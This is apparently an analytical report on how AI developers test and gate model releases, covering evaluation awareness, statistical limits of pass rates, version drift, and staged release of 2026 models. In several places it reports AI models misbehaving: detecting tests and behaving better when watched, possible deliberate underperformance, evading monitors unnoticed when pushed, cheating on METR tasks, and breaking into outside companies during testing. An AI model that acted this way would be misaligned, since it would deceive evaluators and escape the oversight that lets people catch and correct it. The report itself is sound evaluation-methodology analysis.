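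A stronger test is to change the model's awareness of being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. Researchers can do this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity while it works. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as finding that suppressing awareness in that model led to "modest increases" in certain kinds of behaviour, and takes this to mean that awareness makes the model misbehave less.

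Later system cards, from 2026, report similar findings. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but the company had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, describes awareness and reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized".

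The steering results may overstate the effect of evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that the pattern researchers remove may overlap with the one that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If so, the model may misbehave more because steering weakened its refusals rather than because it stopped suspecting a test.

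Instead of changing the model's internal activity, researchers can write a sentence about being tested into its reasoning and let it continue from there. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) found that the open model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with requests from a safety dataset when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Inserted sentences moved compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. A model that recognises a test can therefore behave worse than usual if it mistakes a safety test for a test of instruction-following.

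The results also differ between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* contrasts one group of researchers, who found that stated awareness had little effect on open reasoning models, with another, who found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more. Nayan and colleagues tried harmful requests on 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2 per cent when the prompt described the situation as real. Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results overstate how safe a model is, but this experiment does not clearly support that, because any sign of high stakes may have made the models more careful.

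A model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capability. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could do this without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra tends to do so unprompted, but it makes a surprisingly low score harder to trust.

### What each remedy can fix

The remedies work against different kinds of gaming, and a developer that uses only one of them leaves the others open:

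| Remedy | What it works against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh private tests | Contamination and fitting to an old test | The model may still recognise a test |
| Limited queries | Fitting to a hidden test through its scores | Questions may leak in other ways |
| Scoring rules stated in advance | Choosing the most flattering result | The rule itself may be a poor one |
| Realistic prompts | Recognition by the model | Rare situations may be missing |
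| Outside testers | The developer's choice of prompts, setup and scoring | Their tests may also look like tests |

Keeping a test private does little to stop a model from recognising it as a test. Two of the test sets in Williams and colleagues' study were private to OpenAI, yet GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from one and 99.5 per cent from the other as tests. Basing simulated conversations on real ones helped, since GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

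When testers have to write their own scenarios, adding realistic detail may not be enough to keep a model from recognizing the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, rather than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. If the task makes no sense, a model may recognize the test even when the scenario includes an invented company with a full set of emails. Removing system-prompt instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

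Stating the scoring rule in advance stops a developer from choosing among METR's three figures after seeing them. But it wouldn't have made any of the figures reliable, and METR already had a standard rule.

The best protection against training towards the score is to keep some kinds of test out of training altogether. OpenAI generated half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak collections with an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. If Astra had only learned to resist the familiar attacker, it should do worse on that half. Outside testers can go further and keep their prompts from the developer, but they need enough access and time.

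### If a model recognised every test

A model that could recognise every test could behave perfectly during evaluation and differently after release, which would seem to make the release gate worthless. GPT-5.2 is already close to recognising every traditional test.

The objection applies directly to Astra's clean result on the planted targets. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the situation was contrived and easy to recognise, and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the cases. OpenAI distinguishes such reasoning from oversight gaming, in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The distinction is sound, but it is hard to apply to a clean run, because the model behaves the same whether it holds back out of respect for the rules or because of the grader.

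Still, a model can recognise a test and fail it. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the same kind of planted targets in more than half of its runs. It also cheated openly in METR's tasks, although METR saw it reason about the evaluation environment. A failure at the gate counts even if the model knew it was being tested, so behavioural tests can still stop many bad models, although the value of a pass is in doubt.

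The best reply is that a model can only recognise a test that differs from real use. A model might misbehave in 2 per cent of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognised all of 10,000 traditional tests, it would have no failures, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03 per cent, less than a sixtieth of the real rate. If the developer instead used 1,000 replayed conversations and the model classified 5 per cent of them as tests, as GPT-5.2 did, it would misbehave in about 19 of the other 950. The developer would then measure a rate of about 1.9 per cent, close to the real one.

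Replaying ordinary use works for common failures, but not for dangerous situations too rare to appear in a replay. Testers have to invent those situations, so a model may recognise them as tests. A release gate that relies on good behaviour in these tests is weak, and the developer needs safeguards that would still work if the model behaved badly.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because a company that catches such faults would probably catch worse ones. But it warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released about ten weeks later, showed far fewer faults in OpenAI's tests, which could reflect better behaviour or better concealment. METR believes traditional pre-release tests cannot rule out concealment, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's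 internal systems.

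## Which release guarantees survive

Noisy scores and gamed tests weaken some of a software pipeline's guarantees far more than others. A developer can keep a few of the first six almost intact but has to replace the rest with weaker ones. The seventh, that engineers can undo a bad release, depends on how the rollout works.

### The tested version and the shipped version

A developer can hash a model's weights like any other software package. If the hash of the weights on the public servers matches the one from testing, the weights are the same. This check doesn't depend on chance or on anything the model has learned about tests.

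But users get a whole system, not just the weights. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A tester who runs hacking exercises on the Opus 5.5 weights alone is measuring capabilities that most users cannot reach. Benchmarks have the same problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that one leaderboard scored Claude Fable 5.2 on only 113 of 122 tasks because a fallback model had been involved in the other nine.

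The developer therefore needs a manifest that lists the exact weights, prompts, classifiers, tools, sampling settings and serving software that the testers used. The developer can then compare the manifest with what is running on the servers.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and early September 2025. Anthropic blamed infrastructure alone, so a hash check on the weights would presumably have passed the whole time without revealing the faults.

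- **Routing.** On 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Users who landed on the wrong kind of server tended to stay there.
- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some servers. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word.
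- **A hidden compiler fault.** The same week, engineers rewrote the code that picks the next token and removed a workaround from December 2024, believing that they had fixed the original problem. The workaround had been masking a fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. Without it, the software sometimes dropped the likeliest token.

A manifest would have flagged the faulty configuration on the first day. It would also have flagged the rewritten code, but the engineers had made that change deliberately and considered it an improvement. It would have flagged the 29 August change only if it covered routing, which few people would consider part of a model.

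A flag only prompts a new test, and that test has to be sensitive enough to detect the problem. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a model normally completes 90 per cent of test tasks, and every misrouted request fails. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the success rate drops to 89.3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop, testers would need about 28,000 tasks before the change and as many after it. If 16 per cent are misrouted, about 100 before and 100 after would be enough. Testing each server configuration separately therefore takes far fewer tasks than testing the mixture. Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

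People outside the company see only the model's output. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds no software method that lets users reliably detect when a determined provider substitutes another model. A model's token probabilities can reveal even a minor version change, but the auditor needs a trusted copy for comparison. The provider can also withhold the probabilities, or serve the right model only when a request looks like an audit. The most robust solution is special hardware that certifies which code and weights it is running.

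Some audits work from text alone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* estimates how many requests an auditor needs, a figure that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) writes as

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of requests that the provider diverts to a substitute, $q$ is the chance that a diverted answer is recognisable as the substitute's, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the numerator is about 3, as in the rule of three. If the provider diverts 10 per cent of requests and 30 per cent of those answers are recognisable, the auditor needs about 100 requests. Given suitable prompts, the method could detect the same weights running at lower numerical precision, but not a small change in temperature.

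*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for legitimate changes to a model's settings and counts the answers that would still be very unusual for the claimed model. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights to calculate this, so outsiders can run the test on open models but cannot use it to check which checkpoint of a closed model OpenAI or Anthropic is serving.

The tested and shipped versions can also differ when outside testers get the model before it is final. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to help collect public statements about this testing and spot-checked them. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK's AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By contrast, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

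SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The newer checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had been tested with filters on, so SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts after release.

If an early checkpoint has a dangerous capability, the final model probably has it too. A reassuring result is weaker evidence about the final model, because later training may change the model's behaviour. The developer can check whether the early results still hold by repeating a random sample of the external tests on the final system and publishing both sets of results.

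### What repeats is the rate

A fee function that returns 0 today should return 0 tomorrow. For a model, the equivalent guarantee is about the distribution of results. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 1,000 independent tasks, and a second team tests it on 1,000 new tasks of the same kind. If nothing has changed, the team should find between about 8 and 32 failures 95 per cent of the time.

The usual 95 per cent interval around the first result is narrower, from 11 to 29 failures, because it allows for chance in only one of the two tests. The second result will fall outside it by chance about one time in six, so a team that treats every such case as a discrepancy will spend a lot of time looking for faults that do not exist.

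A release guarantee also has to specify what is held fixed, such as the test questions. SecureBio gave the newer GPT-5.5 checkpoint a score of 52.0 per cent on its virology test, plus or minus 0.3 points, after at least ten runs through 322 questions. A margin that small can only reflect how much the score varies between runs on the same questions. With 322 new questions of the same kind, the score could easily move by 2 or 3 points.

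METR's estimates of the length of task a model can handle are less repeatable. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). A different selection of long tasks could have halved or doubled the estimate for the same model.

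Gaming can distort every repeat of an evaluation in the same way. The developer can therefore promise only that another team using the same system, kind of task and scoring rule will find about the same rate.

### Worse by less than a margin

A non-inferiority test replaces "no worse than before" with "worse by less than an agreed margin". When the margin is relative, losses within it compound from release to release. Suppose the developer lets each new version fail up to 10 per cent more often than the last, and every version uses the whole allowance. Starting from a failure rate of 1 per cent, the next eight releases have rates of 1.10, 1.21, 1.33, 1.46, 1.61, 1.77, 1.95 and 2.14 per cent. The eighth fails 2.1 times as often as the original, since

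$$1.1^8 \approx 2.14,$$

although every version passed. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, eight releases would take less than two years.

Comparing every release with the same reference version stops this drift. If no release may fail more than 1.5 times as often as the reference, the eighth release has the same limit as the first. A release that exceeds the limit can still pass by mistake.

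The fixed comparison can also require fewer runs. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a 10 per cent relative margin is only 0.1 percentage points. If both versions are equally good and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of passing, it needs about 122,000 runs of each. With a 50 per cent margin against the reference, it needs about 4,900. A developer that cannot do enough runs to detect each small increase in the failure rate can still detect a large cumulative increase.

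The reference version must remain available to run, and the comparison must be fair to both models. Old jailbreak prompts can favour the newer model, as they may have done when OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, so testers need to try new attacks on both versions. Even with new attacks, a newer model that is better at recognising tests may seem safer than the reference without being safer.

In practice, system cards mostly compare a model with recent related models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests than Opus 5 gave. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT 5.5* notes that GPT-5.5 resisted jailbreaks slightly less well than GPT-5.4. Small losses like these may be acceptable, but a series of such comparisons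 doesn't show how far the latest model has moved from the one five versions ago.

Dangerous capability can drift upwards in the same way. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be below certain thresholds because it was about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which had not reached them. Anthropic also compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 when it considered help with new biological or chemical weapons. It found only modest differences, and noted that Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. These weaknesses are a stronger argument than similarity, because testers can check for them in every later model. If a developer relies on similarity alone, a series of models, each modestly stronger than the last, can cross a threshold without any single comparison showing it.

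### Good parts, bad system

In March 2026, Anthropic changed how its coding agent, Claude Code, handled the model's earlier reasoning. The software normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its edits. To save users money, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it at every later step too, so Claude kept working with less and less of that record. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive.

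Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the bug to the interaction of three components: Claude Code's conversation management, the interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by employees. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most other tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Testing the assembled system is necessary, but it covers only the situations someone thought to test.

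In April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. But combined with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made Claude worse at coding, and a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days and now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt.

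The miss rates of two safeguards, measured separately, don't determine how many attacks get past both. Suppose a model's refusals miss 10 per cent of attacks and a classifier also misses 10 per cent. Together they miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if the same attacks get past both. The developer has to attack both layers together to measure the combined rate.

When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than the others in the comparison. The complete system may do much better, but Anthropic would need to test it with the safeguards to show this.

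Interactions with other agents produce behaviour that a test of a single model cannot reveal. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested separately whether the model searched for messages from other agents and whether it engaged with messages from outside. A system with a total of ten tools, prompts and safeguards has 45 pairs that could interact, and larger groups add more combinations. The developer can guarantee that the whole system passed in the configurations it tested. It can also test the parts separately to find faults earlier.

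### When a pass expires

A model can fail more often when people start using it differently, even if its weights and settings stay the same. Suppose it misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of chats and 5 per cent of long agent tasks. If agent tasks make up 2 per cent of use, the overall rate is about 0.2 per cent. If their share grows to 20 per cent, the rate rises to almost 1.1 per cent. New tools can have a similar effect, and a better elicitation method can reveal a capability that the original testers missed.

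Developers' policies account for this to different degrees. According to METR's comparison of them, Microsoft repeats its screening tests at least every six months. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. OpenAI extends its rules to an existing model if a change, such as letting users fine-tune it, makes the old reports inapplicable. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, or sooner if the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. OpenAI published new safety evaluations in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) when it updated those two models in October.

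Six months can be too long. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development on a sustained basis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed about six weeks later. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times.

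The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because METR attributed only a majority of the acceleration to AI. METR had also spent months investigating, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from progress and how much from the closer look. Either way, a conclusion that had supported a release in September needed re-examining by early November.

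A pass should specify the users, tools and elicitation methods it covers, and expire on a fixed date or when one of them changes substantially. No list of changes that trigger expiry will ever be complete. For example, few developers would have listed the load-balancing change that sent many Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers.

### Promises about procedure

The developer can still promise that a failed check will stop a release and leave a record, because that promise is about what people do. The developer needs four rules to keep it.

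A release guarantee has to fix its criteria in advance. xAI's policy, as METR quotes it, allows release only if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone who knows how many questions were asked and how many the model answered can check whether it met that condition, even if the questions are poor.

The people who test a model should not decide whether to release it. At Amazon, the testers report to senior leaders, who make the release decision. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it collected evidence on whether the model would speed up AI research but did not try to verify compliance with a threshold, leaving that judgement to Anthropic.

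If required evidence is missing or ambiguous, the default should be no release. Apollo Research received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its launch. According to miclchen, it expected the necessary experiments to take too long and gave no formal assessment. A developer should decide in advance whether release requires such an assessment, so that it doesn't have to decide under pressure to launch. It should also set a rule for ambiguous results. OpenAI suspected that false alarms explained why GPT-5.5 seemed more overconfident than its predecessor, and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz argues that a developer without time to investigate has to assume the worst.

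The record must be complete, including discarded runs, rejected checkpoints and the number of attempts, because nobody can correct for picking the best of ten candidates without knowing there were ten. OpenAI's policy requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, which helps readers see what OpenAI altered after publication.

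These rules make it harder for developers to game the evaluations, but they guarantee only that the process is sound, not that the model is safe. xAI's policy also requires a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty. A company could apply that criterion rigorously, keep perfect records and still release a model that is dishonest in 49 per cent of cases.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and found subtler weaknesses. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it criticised the reasoning in several places and found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. An audit that checked only whether Anthropic had followed its procedure might have found nothing wrong. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy provided for such audits, with roughly annual outside reviews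 of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

| Software promise | Survives chance? | Survives gaming? | What a developer can promise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested version ships | Yes | Yes inside the company; outsiders can check little | The weights, prompts, classifiers and serving settings match the tested ones |
| A repeated test gives the same result | Only as a rate | No, since a distorted rate also repeats | The same kind of test gives the same rate within a stated range |
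| A new version is no worse | No | No, if one version recognises more tests | It is worse by less than a margin, compared with the last version and a fixed one |
| Parts that pass also work together | No | No, since attackers look for weak combinations | The whole system passed in the tested configurations |
| A pass stays valid | No | No, since attackers find new methods | The pass holds until a set date or a listed change |
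| A failed check stops the release and leaves a record | Yes, with criteria fixed in advance | Partly, since the developer can choose weak criteria | The developer followed fixed rules, separated testing from deciding, and kept a full record |

### The comparison with medicines

A statistical gate can still provide a limited guarantee. Regulators approve medicines on statistical evidence too. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers drugs that people take for years for conditions that are not life-threatening. It suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken such a drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. By the rule of three, if none of those 100 has a particular serious reaction, the true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3 per cent.

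Approval doesn't prove that a drug is harmless, but it excludes many bad drugs. US regulators long asked for two successful trials as evidence that a drug works. If each trial has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a useless drug, both will do so for about one useless drug in 1,600. A release gate can limit how often it makes errors in the same way, but this guarantee provides little information about any particular drug or model.

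Medicine has also had to deal with results that don't hold up over time and margins that add up. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a long trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Medical statisticians use the word "biocreep" for the gradual decline in effectiveness that can occur when each new treatment only has to be almost as good as the last.

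The comparison with drug trials fails for frontier models in two ways. A drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Patients' and doctors' expectations can distort the results, so researchers often hide from both who is getting the drug. Testers cannot reliably hide a test from a model, which may behave differently when it is being tested. And while no one is trying to make a drug fail, attackers search for the rare prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

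A drug's side effects mostly harm one patient at a time, so regulators can restrict the drug after doctors report the first cases. But if an AI model helps one person make a biological weapon, the first case may kill thousands of people. Evidence about an AI model may also have less time to accumulate, because developers may replace the model within months, whereas a drug company usually sells the same molecule for decades.

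The medical precedent therefore best supports statistical gates for frequent, moderate failures that no one is trying to provoke, such as an agent deleting files or misreporting its work. It gives much less support to a gate against weapons misuse.

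## Staged release by access and capability

A developer that doubts its evidence doesn't have to choose between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to no one. In a staged release, it gives the model to successively wider groups, or enables its capabilities one after another, and decides at each step whether to continue. Developers stage releases in four ways:

- **By size.** The developer publishes a small version first and larger, more capable ones later.
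- **By users.** Vetted organisations get the model before the public does.
- **By capability.** Everyone gets the model, but some functions stay off or work only for approved users.
- **From inside to outside.** Employees use the model before customers do.

Staged releases and canary releases both start with a small group of users. In a canary release, that group is a random sample, so its failure rate predicts everyone else's, within sampling error. In a staged release, the developer picks the first users because it trusts them or because they have something to protect, so their failure rate is a much poorer guide to everyone else's.

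### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It published versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

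OpenAI used the time between steps to collect evidence, partly through universities. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version before it and 6.07 for the one before that. OpenAI said in November that the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it had learned that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. Its detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

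That last finding is weak, because machine-written spam is hard to recognise and OpenAI had not yet released the most capable version. OpenAI also no longer had sole control over the release, since two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model in August. It could still withhold the next version, but it could not recall earlier ones because it had published their weights.

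### Mythos: nine weeks from partners to the public

The 2026 models run on their developers' servers or those of cloud companies, so the developers can grant access without releasing the weights. On 7 April Anthropic gave the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had a similar model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's reason for concern, which was that Mythos Preview had turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

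Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It wanted to try those safeguards first on an Opus model, where a failure would do less harm.

On 2 June, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined the roughly 50 original partners. Many of the new partners maintain code that lots of other organisations rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the original partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Because of this experience, Anthropic planned to shift its support in the next stage from finding flaws towards fixing them.

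In the same announcement, Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

The two statements may be compatible. On 2 June Anthropic said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were deliberately imprecise. When a classifier detects a question about cybersecurity, or almost any question about biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and would sometimes affect harmless requests. It cited more than 1,000 hours of attacks by outside testers as evidence that the safeguards were strong. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, though the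 UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Since Anthropic's published condition had no pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met or loosened it.

Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with the cybersecurity blocks lifted. Jacobs's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* reports that Diane Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, said testing and feedback since April had helped shape this arrangement. But the partners had little reason to attack the public version's safeguards, so the evidence for those safeguards came from hired testers.

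Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models on 9 November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than version 5.1, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, the classifiers have become more precise, but the lower block rate could also mean that they let more attacks through.

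### A few days for Astra, two weeks for Argon

OpenAI already had separate models for security work, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. By June 2026, it gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by both user group and capability. On 3 September it gave access to selected organisations in its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders and promised access to most paying users and to developers "in the coming days". Users on the free and cheapest plans would not get access, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. For advanced cyber work, OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later through a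 tier called Daybreak Blue. It did not say what evidence it would need from either initial group before giving the next one access.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the first stage was meant to give businesses time to fix vulnerabilities. A large company can hardly find serious flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes in a few days, so any useful head start must have come from the longer-lasting limits on Astra's cyber functions.

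Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to members of its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations that use its models for cyber defence. Fairwind had more than 650 partners before Argon, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams and must track how employees use it. Google said paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would be next, but Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* notes that the company set no date for a public release.

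The second stage began two weeks later and added subscribers to a cheaper plan. Google kept testing the model in between, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The results it published with the expansion measured usefulness. Google programmers' agents had submitted over 35 per cent more code, and engineers had reversed nearly a third fewer changes. Those figures may show that Argon writes better code, but they don't measure whether strangers can misuse it.

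| Release | First users | Wider access | Published condition for widening | Did the first stage change the next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Anyone, with the smallest version | Three larger versions over nine months | Factors to weigh, no pass mark | Yes, survey results influenced the last step |
| Mythos class | About 50 partners | About 200 partners after eight weeks; a restricted version for everyone a week later | Safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, no pass mark | Yes for the choice of partners and support, less clearly for the public version |
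| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations | Most paying users, planned within days | None in the announcement | No change announced |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cyber defenders | Paying users after two weeks | Next groups named, no test stated | No safety-related change reported |

Some release stages are unrelated to safety. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for two weeks, and planned to charge extra after that until it had enough computing capacity. Free Gemini users were still waiting for Argon after paying members of the public had access, but a subscription fee does little to stop a well-funded attacker.

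### Employees as the first users

Before customers get access to a model, the developer's own staff use it, and testers run it with its refusals and classifiers switched off. Public release mainly adds the risk of misuse by outsiders. Inside the company, the bigger risks are that the model does something nobody authorised, that someone steals it, or that it passes its faults on to the models it helps build.

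Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during developers' tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside companies by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all during such tests. A gate that controls only public release would not have prevented any of them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two of its incidents.

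On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They apply at different points in a model's life:

- **Internal use.** Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Staff could use it only in limited ways while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **Public release.** Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable ones.
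- **Building the next model.** It will experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop later ones.
- **Training.** It moved pretraining, the first and longest part of training, for its next model from November to January.

Some reports confused the pause in releases with the pause in pretraining. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to the public release, whereas Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* makes clear that they apply to pretraining. The pause in releases has no end date. Anthropic will lift it when the classifiers reach a standard that the company has not quantified.

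Under the 14-day wait, help with AI research is a capability with its own gate. Amodei also proposes a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Suppose a company can run 1,000 independent, closely monitored tasks a day during the wait. If no task fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate in such tasks of about 0.02 per cent after 14 days and about 0.003 per cent after 90. The longer wait also leaves time for slower work, such as an outside investigation. METR's study of Anthropic's pace of development took months. Neither wait would reveal a fault that the model hides whenever it recognises a test.

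### Four premises

The case for staging a release rests on four premises:

1. Early users reveal the failures that matter later.
2. The developer notices those failures before they do much damage.
3. The developer expands access only if the findings justify it.
4. The developer can withdraw access if something goes wrong.

If all four hold, a bad model harms few people, and later users get a better one.

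Vetting makes early users less representative of later ones, because it screens out the people most likely to misuse the model. Suppose 200 partners have 50 users each, and one person in 100,000 in the general public would try to use the model for a serious attack. Even without vetting, a group of 10,000 would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, while a public release to 10 million people would include about 100. A first stage without misuse is therefore almost no evidence that the safeguards work. The first stage gives better evidence about faults that appear in legitimate use, provided early users do the same kind of work as later ones.

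Other harms arise when many users' individually harmless actions add up. The first Glasswing partners found about 200 severe flaws each. If each of the next 150 partners found as many, maintainers would have another 30,000 to check and repair. The lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, is quoted by Willison and was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports in April. No single partner would see this overload in its own results, but Anthropic noticed it after the first stage. A limited release can therefore reveal a problem of scale if someone looks at the combined results.

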